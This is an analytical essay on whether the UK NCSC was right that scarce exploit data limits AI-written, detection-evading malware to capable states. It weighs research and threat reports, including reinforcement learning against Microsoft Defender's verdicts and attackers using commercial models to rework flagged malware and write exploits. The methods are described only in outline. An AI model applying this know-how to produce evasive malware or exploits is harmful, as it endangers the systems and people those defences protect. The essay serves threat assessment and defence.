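# The NCSC's judgement that scarce exploit data limits AI-enabled malware to capable states

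## What did the NCSC judge in January 2024?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. On 24 January 2024 it published an assessment of what artificial intelligence would do for attackers over the next two years. The assessment covered malware, which is software that damages, spies on or takes control of a computer system. The NCSC judged that AI could generate malware that evades detection, but only if it was trained on "quality exploit data". It also judged that highly capable states were best placed to use AI for advanced operations of this kind.

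The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* consists of eleven numbered paragraphs, a table and a list of key judgements. Its analysts drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. The public text contains no cases, figures or references, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the judgement about exploit data is based on intelligence about what states hold or on general reasoning about how AI models learn. The assessment covers the two years to January 2026, though several of its statements about data extend only "to 2025". It does not cover attacks on AI systems themselves.

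### Malware, detection and training

An attacker can get malware onto a computer by persuading somebody to open a file, or by using a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, so an exploit for one can work even against a system whose owner installs every update. According to Computer Weekly's *Zero-day exploits increasingly sought out by attackers*, an advisory from the NCSC and its allies on the most widely used vulnerabilities of 2023 described both state-backed and financially motivated attackers turning to zero-days.

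Antivirus products traditionally scan every file on a device for known signatures, according to *To AV, or not to AV?*, a post by Stuart G on the NCSC's blog. A signature is a pattern that identifies code defenders have already seen, so new code is harder to catch. The NCSC's *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* advises organisations to assume that some malware will get in and to keep further defences behind their filters, so that an attack can still fail after its malware evades detection.

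The other half of the argument is about how models learn. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns the relationships between words from a very large amount of text, typically from the open internet. Developers can then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of data. The NCSC's *AI and cyber security*, a guide for managers from February 2024, described the output of such tools as "only as good as the data they are trained on". Applying that rule to malware leads to something like the January judgement. A model that has seen few good exploits should write poor ones, and the best exploits are worth most to their owners while they stay secret. The NCSC did not set out these steps or use the word "scarce", but they are the most natural way to get from the general rule to its conclusion. The premise is open to dispute.

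In March 2023, two of the agency's technical directors, David C and Paul J, wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that the models of the day suited simple tasks. For anything complex, an expert would find it easier to write the malware from scratch than to correct the model's output. They saw a low risk of a less-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware, and they expected the trade-off to change as models improved. In their account, the obstacle was unreliable output and the skill needed to check it. The 2024 assessment introduced exploit data as a condition.

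### The wording of paragraph 6

The NCSC expressed a different degree of certainty in each of its four sentences on malware. It judged that AI was "likely" to help with malware and exploit development, vulnerability research and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the same network) by making existing techniques more efficient. It added that this work would still rely on human expertise in the near term, so any limited uplift (an increase in what an attacker can do because of AI) would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable.

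The NCSC wrote that AI "has the potential to" produce malware that "could evade detection by current security filters", but that the model would first have to be trained on "quality exploit data". It also judged that there was a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had "repositories of malware that are large enough to effectively train an AI model".

Between those two sentences, the NCSC moved from "quality exploit data", which it named as the requirement but did not define, to collections of malware. The two overlap, but an exploit takes advantage of a flaw, while plenty of malware uses no exploit and depends on a user opening the wrong attachment. A large collection of malware can therefore contain few exploits. The measure also changed, from the quality of the data to the size of the repository. In its press release of the same day, the NCSC described generative AI as constrained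 by both the quantity and the quality of its training data. It did not specify in either document how much data would be enough, or what kind.

### What "realistic possibility" means

British intelligence analysts attach fixed ranges of probability to such phrases. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organisation, traced the practice to a scale it developed in the early 2000s. Analysts across the intelligence community now use an updated version, for which the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) is responsible. The figures below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

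| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. A continuous scale, as Defence Intelligence explained, would give a false impression of accuracy.

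"Realistic possibility" therefore means just below even odds. On the NCSC's own scale, it was slightly more likely than not that highly capable states did not have enough malware to train a model for this purpose.

The chance that such a state already had a working model must be lower still, or at most equal, because the agency made data a necessary condition and nowhere called it a sufficient one. Write D for the event that highly capable states hold suitable data, and M for the event that they have used it to build a model that generates malware able to evade detection. Since M cannot happen without D,

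P(M) = P(D) × P(M given D).

Because P(D) is between 0.4 and 0.5, P(M) is below one half whatever the second factor is. The agency gave no figure for that factor. If, for example, a state with the data had an even chance of having tried and succeeded, P(M) would be between 0.20 and 0.25, at or just above the top of the "highly unlikely" range.

The NCSC states the condition using "has the potential to" and "could", neither of which is on the yardstick. PHIA warns analysts against this type of phrasing, giving the example "if X were to occur then Y might happen". The NCSC therefore gives a probability for its claim about states' repositories but not for the proposition that makes those repositories matter.

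The NCSC also did not publish a confidence rating, so readers of the January assessment have to guess how sound and stable the basis for its judgement is. In the scheme PHIA describes, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability that a statement is true. They base the rating on the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. A 45% judgement based on good intelligence about a slow-moving matter deserves more weight than one based on inference about a technology that changes every few months.

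### Who stood to gain

The document's strongest wording about data is in the key judgements at the front. There the NCSC judged that more sophisticated uses of AI in cyber operations were "highly likely" (a probability of 80% to 90%) to be restricted to attackers with quality training data, significant expertise in both AI and cyber operations, and resources. Data is one of several requirements, and "sophisticated uses" covers more than malware.

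In paragraph 8, the NCSC ranked the attackers. It judged that highly capable states were "almost certainly best placed" to harness AI in advanced operations, but this only compared them with other attackers. The agency could therefore be at least 95% sure that these states were best placed and less than 50% sure that they had enough malware to train on. It judged that other states, and most companies that sell hacking capability to governments, would gain moderately over eighteen months in social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information), reconnaissance and exfiltration (removing stolen data), but it did not include malware in that list. Established criminal groups were "likely to have enough training data and resource to gain some uplift". The NCSC therefore thought it more probable that criminals had enough data for some gain than that states had enough for malware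 that evades detection. The two judgements are compatible, since making such malware is a much harder goal, but they make it hard to describe data as something only states had.

The assessment also contains a table of expected uplift for three classes of attacker. Its row on tools appears below, after a summary of how the agency described each class.

| | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminal groups | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
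|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and means | Expert in both AI and cyber operations, with ample resources | Competent in cyber operations, but short of some resources | Beginners in cyber operations, with few resources |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |

The table's key lists four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, "uplift" and significant uplift. "Moderate" therefore ranks below "uplift". The first cell gives a probability, while the other two give the size of the uplift.

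This row is hard to reconcile with paragraph 6. There, the NCSC judged it highly likely that any uplift in malware development would go only to attackers who were already capable, yet in the table novices gain moderately and the skilled middle group gains almost nothing. One possible explanation, suggested by the phrase "from low base", is that someone who could previously write no malware gains a good deal from a model that writes ordinary malware, while a professional gains little. Another is that the middle group will, according to the table, pass AI-enabled tools on to novices, who would then improve without developing anything themselves. The NCSC offered neither explanation. Both are plausible, but the second fits better with paragraph 6, which is about development.

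### How long the barrier would last

In paragraph 10, the NCSC extended its argument about data from malware to other operations. It said the barriers to scaling up automated reconnaissance, social engineering and malware were "all primarily related to data". It expected these barriers to fall as attacks succeeded, because each theft would give attackers more data to train on. It judged that their data would almost certainly improve "to 2025 and beyond".

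It is easy to see how stolen data could improve phishing, since stolen correspondence shows a model how a target's colleagues write. It is much less clear how it would improve malware, because most victims of data theft hold no exploits. Pavel Goldman-Kalaydin of the technology firm Sumsub, interviewed about the assessment for *The NCSC’s Artificial Intelligence Warning* (Muncaster, 2024), described the data at risk as personal information, financial records, intellectual property and logs. None of that would obviously help a model write code that evades detection, and the NCSC did not say which kinds of stolen data would improve which kinds of attack.

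In paragraph 9, the NCSC also saw a realistic possibility that expertise, resources and access to data would become less important over time, as more sophisticated models spread and more people used them. Publicly available models had already largely removed the need for attackers to build their own, especially for simple operations such as targeted phishing emails. The NCSC also judged it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. It reported in its press release that the National Crime Agency had already seen criminals develop generative AI and offer it as a service. A shortage of data limits who can build such a tool, but does little to limit who can use it once the builder sells it.

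The whole assessment assumed that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. The NCSC defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave artificial general intelligence as an example. It said the assumption needed to be kept under review because a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits. This is good practice by the standards of PHIA, which expects analysts to understand what it would mean for an assessment if its assumptions proved wrong. But models could become far better at writing code without anyone calling the change transformative, and the assessment covers that case only with the realistic possibility in paragraph 9. By May 2025 the NCSC had published a new assessment, in which it expected skilled attackers to be using AI-enabled automation to aid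 evasion by 2027.

### How the press reported it

Several reports made the possibility sound more certain than the NCSC had. Tech Monitor wrote that nation-states had "likely" developed AI malware, and that the NCSC thought several were "probably in possession" of AI-generated malware able to evade sophisticated antivirus software. Both "likely" and "probably" indicate a 55% to 75% chance, while the NCSC's own phrase indicates a chance below 50%. Tech Monitor also described finished malware, whereas the NCSC had referred to the material for training a model.

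The headline of TNW's *States could already produce AI malware that evades cybersecurity defences, experts warn* (2024) did the same, although the article quoted the sentence about repositories accurately. It also reproduced the yardstick, explaining "realistic possibility" as "not quite odds-on, but near enough". Crouse (2024), in *UK Study*, reported that nation-states were the only groups likely to have the data at that time, but the NCSC had not said that even they were likely to have it.

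Alston & Bird's *National Cyber Security Centre Forecasts Upcoming Cyber Threats with AI Use*, a law firm's note to clients, also misreports the judgement. It misquotes the central condition as "only if it is trained to exploit data", which turns a requirement about training material into one about the model's purpose. It also says that highly capable states, companies selling to states and organised criminal groups all had enough exploit data to use AI in sophisticated attacks, but the NCSC had not made that claim about the companies.

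Other accounts stayed closer to the text. Muncaster reported that the capability would "likely remain solely in sophisticated actors' hands", which is, if anything, weaker than the agency's "highly likely". A Reuters report published by TechCentral kept the comparative wording, saying that state-backed hackers were "best placed" to use AI to generate advanced malware, and noted that opportunistic hackers would gain the most capability. The Independent's *AI will increase global ransomware threat, UK cyber security chiefs warn* led on ransomware and novice criminals, as the NCSC's own press release had. The release put ransomware in its headline and gave one sentence to the limits of training data.

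## Does malware that evades detection need scarce training data?

The NCSC's reasoning about exploit data has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can generate malware that evades detection only if someone has trained it on quality exploit data.
2. Such data is scarce.
3. Highly capable states are more likely to hold it than other attackers are.
4. Highly capable states therefore gain most from AI in this area.

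The NCSC stated the first premise and implied the other two. The argument needs exploit data to be scarce, because a requirement that everyone can meet gives nobody an advantage. But it depends most on the first premise, because if a model can learn to evade detection without exploit data, a shortage of that data need not hold anyone back.

### The case for each premise

Mercer and Watson (2024) give the fullest defence of this reasoning in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a briefing paper from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They argued that language models learn mostly from commonplace, unsophisticated code, because good collections of malicious code are rarely public. Putting such code into a model raises legal and ethical problems, and sharing live malware among researchers is awkward. Developers had already fine-tuned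 models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT on malicious content, but Mercer and Watson thought even these lacked the stealthiest and most reliable techniques, which were too valuable for their owners to give away when a single exploit could sell for up to $7 million.

Exploits also keep their value for a long time if nobody reveals them. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a 2026 commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the defence think tank RUSI, cites RAND research which found that zero-day exploits stay useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. Their owners therefore have a strong reason to keep them off the internet, which also keeps them out of the data that most models learn from.

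The evidence for the third premise is weaker. Mercer and Watson wrote that only states, platform owners and security vendors had access to the most sophisticated malware, but their source was paragraph 6 of the NCSC's assessment, so their claim is not independent support. Their claim is also stronger than the NCSC's, which put the chance that highly capable states held enough malware at just below even and did not mention platform owners or vendors.

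### Samples, exploits and detection records

"Quality exploit data" could mean at least three things, which differ in what a model could learn from them and how much of them is public.

| Data | What a model could learn | What is public | What is mostly private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware samples | How working malware is built | Millions of files, nearly all of them already detected | Malware that nobody has caught |
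| Exploits | How to use a vulnerability | Exploits for many known vulnerabilities | Exploits for zero-days |
| Detection records | What security products catch and miss | Scan results from about 70 antivirus products | Security companies' data from customers' machines |

The data most directly useful for evading detection is records of which files detectors caught or missed. Whether a file gets through depends on the detector as well as the file, since one product may miss what another catches, and an update can quickly change the result. Exploits mainly serve other purposes. Mercer and Watson divided malware into six functions, listing vulnerabilities under getting onto a machine and gaining higher permissions, and treating stealth as a separate function.

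The NCSC's phrase still makes some sense, because security products have no signature for a zero-day exploit, and using one can spare an attacker from having to trick a user, which can attract attention. But malware sent as an email attachment also has to get past email filters, and a collection of exploits would do little to help with that.

Whether malware needs scarce training data to evade detection also depends on the kind of detector. In Expel's *AI malware*, a security company's review of popular claims, the researcher Marcus Hutchins objects that malware that rewrites its own code has existed for decades. He says this is why the industry stopped relying on fixed signatures and adopted other methods, such as watching how programs behave. Hutchins was criticising the idea that AI will make antivirus useless, but his point is also relevant to the first premise. A model can write new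 code without rare training data, and being new can be enough to get code past a signature. Getting past a product that monitors behaviour is much harder, so the NCSC's condition is more plausible in that case. The NCSC referred only to "current security filters", without specifying which.

### What the public collections contain

Malware samples are not scarce. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes a dataset of nearly 20 million Windows files that two security companies gathered between January 2017 and April 2019. It includes 9.9 million malware files, disarmed so they will not run, along with the number of security vendors that detected each one. Two earlier datasets, EMBER2017 and EMBER2018, cover about a million files each but contain only measurements of the files.

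The successor to those two, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files, half of them malicious, that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Joyce and colleagues could not release the files either. Researchers who want original malware files can use other sources, such as MalwareBazaar, a free exchange for samples, or VirusShare, which supplied the malware for one of the two datasets in *RS-Del* (2023).

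In paragraph 6, the NCSC asked whether states had repositories "large enough" to train a model. If size were the only requirement, a criminal group or a university could probably meet it too. States and large companies can still collect more, since Harang and Rudd report that commercial detectors train on tens to hundreds of millions of samples. But nothing in the NCSC's assessment suggests ten million samples would be too few.

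The way Joyce and colleagues labelled their files limits the quality of their data for training a model to write malware that evades detection. They scanned each file again at least 30 days after it first appeared, then labelled it malicious if five or more unrelated antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did. Malware that still evaded every product, the kind an attacker would most like a model to copy, would therefore be labelled benign.

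A beginner can use old, detected samples to train a model on what working malware looks like, but defenders have already learned from the same files. EMBER2024's "challenge set" is closer to what the NCSC seems to have had in mind. It contains 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first and that enough of them caught later. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detection model released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of ordinary malware when set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless files, but does substantially worse on the challenge set. So there is a public record of successful evasion, but it is small and consists of files that defenders used to miss.

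The collections contain few identifiable exploits. Joyce and colleagues could tag only 2,991 files, fewer than 0.2% of the malicious ones, with a vulnerability they exploit. The true number may be higher, because the tags come from antivirus labels that often lack detail.

Exploits for known vulnerabilities are easy to find elsewhere, in archives such as Exploit-DB, and this can make tests of AI agents unreliable. An unedited draft of the Turing Institute paper, Mercer and Watson's *Generative AI in Cyber Security* (2024), discusses a test in which agents built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities they were given. Another researcher then found public exploits for 11 of those vulnerabilities. The agents could search the web, so they may have copied some of their exploits.

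The second premise is therefore true only of undisclosed exploits, undetected malware and up-to-date detection data, which are scarce. Malware in general is abundant.

### Learning from feedback

A model can sometimes learn a task without examples of success. In reinforcement learning, it makes attempts, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list of names, and ten tests check the result. Its first four attempts pass 2, 3, 3 and 8 tests. The average is 4, so the attempts score −2, −1, −1 and +4 relative to it. Training shifts the model towards programs like the fourth and away from programs like the other three. After many rounds, it may pass all ten tests even though nobody has shown it a correct program.

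The method works only if the model can already succeed occasionally, at least in part. If all four attempts pass no tests, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing.

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues applied the idea to malware in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), long before the NCSC's assessment. They trained software to alter existing malware files, rewarding it whenever a detector classified the altered file as harmless. The detector gave only a yes-or-no answer. The software got between 10% and 24% of the files held back from training past the detector, depending on the type of malware. Random alterations worked on between 9% and 23%, so the training added very little. The detector was also a research model, weaker than a commercial product. When the team ran ten of the altered files, two no longer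 worked properly.

*MERLIN* (2022) later reported stronger results. One learning method got 30% of its files past a well-known commercial antivirus product, and another got 70% past it. Both projects still needed existing malware samples to start from, although they didn't need examples of evasion.

The most direct test of the NCSC's first premise came in August 2025, when Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank presented a language model that writes new malware. *Training Specialist Models* (Avery, 2025) starts with a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) with 7 billion parameters. Avery first fine-tuned it on 53,000 examples, of which 88% were solutions to ordinary programming problems and 12% were malware code. Avery then trained it with reinforcement learning, using Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely used commercial security product, to check the malware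 it wrote.

According to Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*, the finished model produced malware that evaded Microsoft Defender in about 8% of attempts. DeepSeek's R1, a general model about a hundred times larger, succeeded in 1.1%, and Anthropic's Claude in less than 1%. Avery's slides list computing costs of $250 for the first stage and $1,100 for the second. Windows Central reports a total of $1,500 to $1,600 and about three months of work.

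Avery concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind "does not require a dataset of examples". That is true of the second stage, but the first used about 6,400 examples of malware code. Their source matters for the NCSC's argument, because Avery generated them, like the rest of the 53,000, with DeepSeek R1, which is free to download. Windows Central reports that Avery had struggled to get conventional malware for training, so the shortage was real, but an experienced specialist got round it in a few months for less than the price of a good laptop.

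This is strong evidence against the first premise as the NCSC worded it. It is weaker evidence that evasion has become easy, since the model succeeded only 8% of the time, against one product in one laboratory. That success rate is more useful to an attacker who can test every file privately, and so needs only one that works, than to one who has to release files untested and will set off a lot of alarms.

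Mercer and Watson anticipated this. Their draft describes malware that improves through automated testing against simulated antivirus systems, and calls the strategy "not only plausible but increasingly feasible". They present this as a future development and do not connect it to their argument about scarce data, though it weakens that argument considerably.

### Was data the obstacle at all?

Observers in 2024 agreed that AI could not yet write advanced malware. Mercer and Watson attributed this to poor reasoning as well as poor data. They argued that good malware has to balance stealth, security and function, and that the models of the time lacked the foresight to do that.

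They also noted that detections of novel malware had not noticeably risen since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. This is reasonable evidence that AI had not caused a large increase in crude new malware, but it is much weaker evidence about malware that evades detection, which detection counts exclude by definition.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the NCSC's counterpart, reached a similar view of the technology in *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* (2024). According to heise online's *BSI*, the office found that language models could write simple malware, but it knew of none that could write advanced, previously unknown malware on its own, and said the automatic adaptation of existing malware was still mainly a research subject. Its president, like the NCSC, assumed no significant breakthrough in AI in the near future. heise online called the German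 report "strikingly less alarmist" than the British one, but the two were close on malware. The BSI described what existed in April 2024, while the NCSC described what might become possible with the right data.

If weak reasoning was the main obstacle, general models should get better at this work as their reasoning improves, even without special data. This has happened with exploits. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations because of the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes these skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, and reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Anthropic itself made the slightly weaker claim that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these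 abilities. The model may well have learned from public exploits and security research in its general training data, but that data was available to any developer.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on new tests of this skill. One test used 41 vulnerabilities, all since fixed, in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model received the vulnerable software and the fix, and had to produce a working exploit. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 cases, while no other model that Anthropic ran did so in any. On a broader set of 898 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended vulnerability in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier that year.

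Publicly known exploits for one vulnerability worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, had privately discussed the approach it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". This is only one example, but it is hard to explain as copying an existing exploit, whether published or secret.

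The ability also does not seem to be limited to one company. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, notes the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model needs scarce data to write good exploits. They do not show that a model can write malware that evades detection, because none of the tests included security software to detect the model's activity.

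### Why states may still have the advantage

Other tests are also limited by their lack of real defences. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos Preview against a simulated company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours to take over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version did so in six of ten and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed. But AISI's networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have triggered alerts. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

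An attacker who wants a model to learn evasion needs a check that those simulations lacked, one that resembles the target's actual defences and keeps up with them as they change. Those defences may combine several products with human analysts. When Anderson and colleagues retrained their detector on altered ransomware, the success rate of new evasion attempts fell from 12% to 8%. Every file in the EMBER2024 challenge set got past all the products at first but was detected later. Evasion therefore takes continuing work, which states can sustain more easily than most criminals can. States are also better able to build a private copy of a particular target's defences.

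The evidence on expertise points the same way, though less strongly. Avery's experiment was cheap, but it still took Avery, an offensive security professional, three months. Tuncdogan expects human skill to remain the deciding factor once attackers and defenders have similar tools. However, Cheng and colleagues expect exploit development to require "dramatically less specialist expertise" as models like Mythos spread, which they predicted in May 2026 would take six to twelve months. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated that rival companies would release similar models in six to eighteen months.

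Computing power is unlikely to be the barrier at the scale of Avery's model, which cost $1,350 to train. It is a much bigger obstacle to building a frontier model, but an attacker who can use someone else's does not need to build one.

The third premise is strongest when it comes to secrecy. A state with undisclosed exploits has something that no public dataset contains, whether it trains a model on them or uses them directly. AI could erode this advantage too. Tuncdogan reports that Mythos Preview helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone, and once the browser's developers fix such a flaw, any secret exploit for it begins to lose its value.

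## Who has gained from AI in making malware?

The two years that the NCSC's assessment covered ended in January 2026, so it is now possible to compare its judgements with what attackers have done. Three are specific enough to check:

1. More advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely" before 2025.
2. Any AI help with malware and exploits would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable, and sophisticated uses only to those with quality training data, expertise and resources.
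3. Criminal groups and less capable states would gain mainly in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration, with "minimal uplift" in tools such as malware.

Many of the best-documented cases date from 2026, after the two years the forecast covered. They are relevant to whether AI needs special data before it can help with malware, but they don't test the forecast itself.

### The first cases

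The first prediction seems to have held, judging by public evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that attackers in 2024 used AI mostly for technical support, and that Google did not find malware that calls a language model while running until 2025. It lists five malware families with new AI features, of which three had been seen in real operations and two were rated experimental.

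One of the experimental families, PROMPTFLUX, comes closest to what the NCSC had in mind. Its author wanted Gemini, Google's commercial model, to keep rewriting the malware so that antivirus products would not detect it. When Google found it in June 2025, the rewriting function was switched off and the malware could not compromise a device or a network. The author is unknown, though the file names suggest a criminal looking for money.

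### States

The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using new malware against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls it LameHug, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. The malware was disguised as an image generator while it used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, to generate commands for collecting documents and details of the victim's computer. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The AI added little, because such commands are routine for a system administrator and the attackers could have written them into the malware themselves. Google gave no figures on how often security products detected it.

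An Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, used Gemini for research as it moved from public hacking tools to malware of its own. If Iran belongs in the NCSC's middle category of attackers, that looks like more than "minimal uplift", but the agency named no countries. The group also gave away the address of its control server and an encryption key when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained them, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

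The most important state case appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic calls the attacker GTG-20006 and considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It set up AI agents to check whether security products had flagged its malware and to rework any flagged malware until the products no longer detected it. The group then used the reworked malware in live operations.

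GTG-20006 did this with commercial Claude models, and Anthropic mentions no special training. The security products' verdicts provided the useful information, much as in Avery's experiment, except that here nobody retrained the model. The case therefore supports the NCSC's ranking of attackers, because a capable state got help with evasion, but not its reason for the ranking, because any customer could use the model. However, the group brought its own malware and skilled operators, which a beginner would lack. Anthropic writes only that attackers can "at least in theory" now get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them, and its concern is with defences that rely on static detections alone, the easiest kind to get past.

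Attackers have made some use of data about vulnerabilities by giving it to a model as reference material, whereas the NCSC expected them to train a model on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes attackers experimenting with a public collection that draws on more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases. WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported flaws for rewards, gathered the cases between 2010 and 2016. Referring to this material while it works can help a model find flaws it would otherwise miss. Good data may therefore still be useful, but this collection is free.

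A second espionage operation in Anthropic's report, GTG-10007, produced such data itself. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably live in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They used Claude to search for vulnerabilities around the clock. They found several previously unknown ones in a major intrusion-detection product and confirmed them in their own laboratory. Another automated workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month. The operators kept the working exploits in a private collection.

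It is unclear whether GTG-10007 counts as a state. Anthropic describes its intelligence gathering as aligned with state priorities, but one of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another. Whoever employed them, these operators used AI to build a store of exploits, which the NCSC had assumed an attacker would need before AI could be of much use.

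### Criminals and hacktivists

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) included a case of "no-code malware". A UK-based criminal, GTG-5004, had used Claude to develop and market several versions of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the ransomware had "advanced evasion capabilities" and that GTG-5004 sold it on darknet forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller appeared unable to build the complex parts without AI.

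This fits the NCSC's table, which had novices gaining moderately, better than its second prediction, that the sellers of AI-enabled tools would be capable groups. This seller was not especially capable. But "advanced evasion capabilities" describes the ransomware's features, not how often it got past security products on victims' machines.

Most criminal use of AI has been closer to the third prediction. When Google Threat Intelligence Group reviewed AI tools on underground forums in 2025, nearly all the notable ones advertised help with phishing, although some also offered to write malware. In 2026, Anthropic described suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, who used Claude mainly to find ways into systems and steal data. One used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another extracted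 data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. These are large gains in reconnaissance and exfiltration, but most of the intrusions began with stolen credentials and so relied little on sophisticated malware.

Two cases from 2026 are harder to reconcile with the prediction. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale against a popular system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second check after the password), though an attacker still needed a valid login. Google worked with the tool's vendor and may have prevented the attack. It did not identify the AI model, but did not think it was Gemini. The case fits the second prediction because these criminals were already well established, but a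 zero-day is more than "minimal uplift" in tools.

The other attacker was a lone French-speaking hacktivist, in the class that the NCSC ranked lowest. According to Anthropic, they used Claude to write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four victims' sites. Over the whole campaign, they broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, using stolen access to Claude. How much AI helped depends on how skilled the hacktivist already was, which is hard to establish from a record of what they did with it.

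### VoidLink

In December 2025, Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, found a few samples of VoidLink, an unfamiliar Linux malware framework for controlling compromised cloud systems. Check Point's analysts attributed it to Chinese-affiliated developers who were highly skilled in several programming languages. Leaked planning documents seemed to confirm that an organisation was behind it, as they laid out more than 30 weeks of work for three teams.

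An AI model wrote the documents. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that one person probably directed the project, using TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding assistant. Work seems to have begun in late November 2025. By 4 December, about a week later, VoidLink was functional and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

Check Point's analysts then gave the leaked specifications to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and asked it to build the framework in stages. The resulting code resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This is better evidence about training data than most threat reports offer, because the analysts needed only a general coding model and a detailed plan. The developer contributed that plan, which took considerable knowledge of malware to produce, and some existing code as a starting point. VoidLink is therefore strong evidence that such malware doesn't require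 special data or a large team, but it doesn't show that expertise has stopped mattering. Check Point called the result stealthy, but reported neither victims nor tests against security products.

The table compares the main cases. None is known to have involved a model that the attacker had specially trained.

| Case | Attacker | Model | What the AI did | Did it evade detection? | Special data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
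| LameHug (June 2025) | APT28, Russian state | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | Wrote commands for collecting files | Not reported | None known |
| Ransomware (August 2025) | UK-based seller | Claude, commercial | Helped develop and market it | Described as a feature | None known |
| VoidLink (from November 2025) | Probably one skilled developer | Unnamed, in a commercial tool | Planned it and wrote most of the code | Unclear | None known; some existing code |
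| Zero-day exploit (May 2026) | Criminal groups | Unidentified | Helped find the flaw and write the exploit | Google found it first | Unknown |
| GTG-20006 (September 2026) | Suspected Russian state group | Claude, commercial | Reworked malware that products had flagged | Yes, after reworking | Security products' verdicts |
| GTG-10007 (September 2026) | Chinese-speaking espionage operators | Claude, commercial | Found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits | Not reported | Its own growing knowledge base |

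### What threat reports miss

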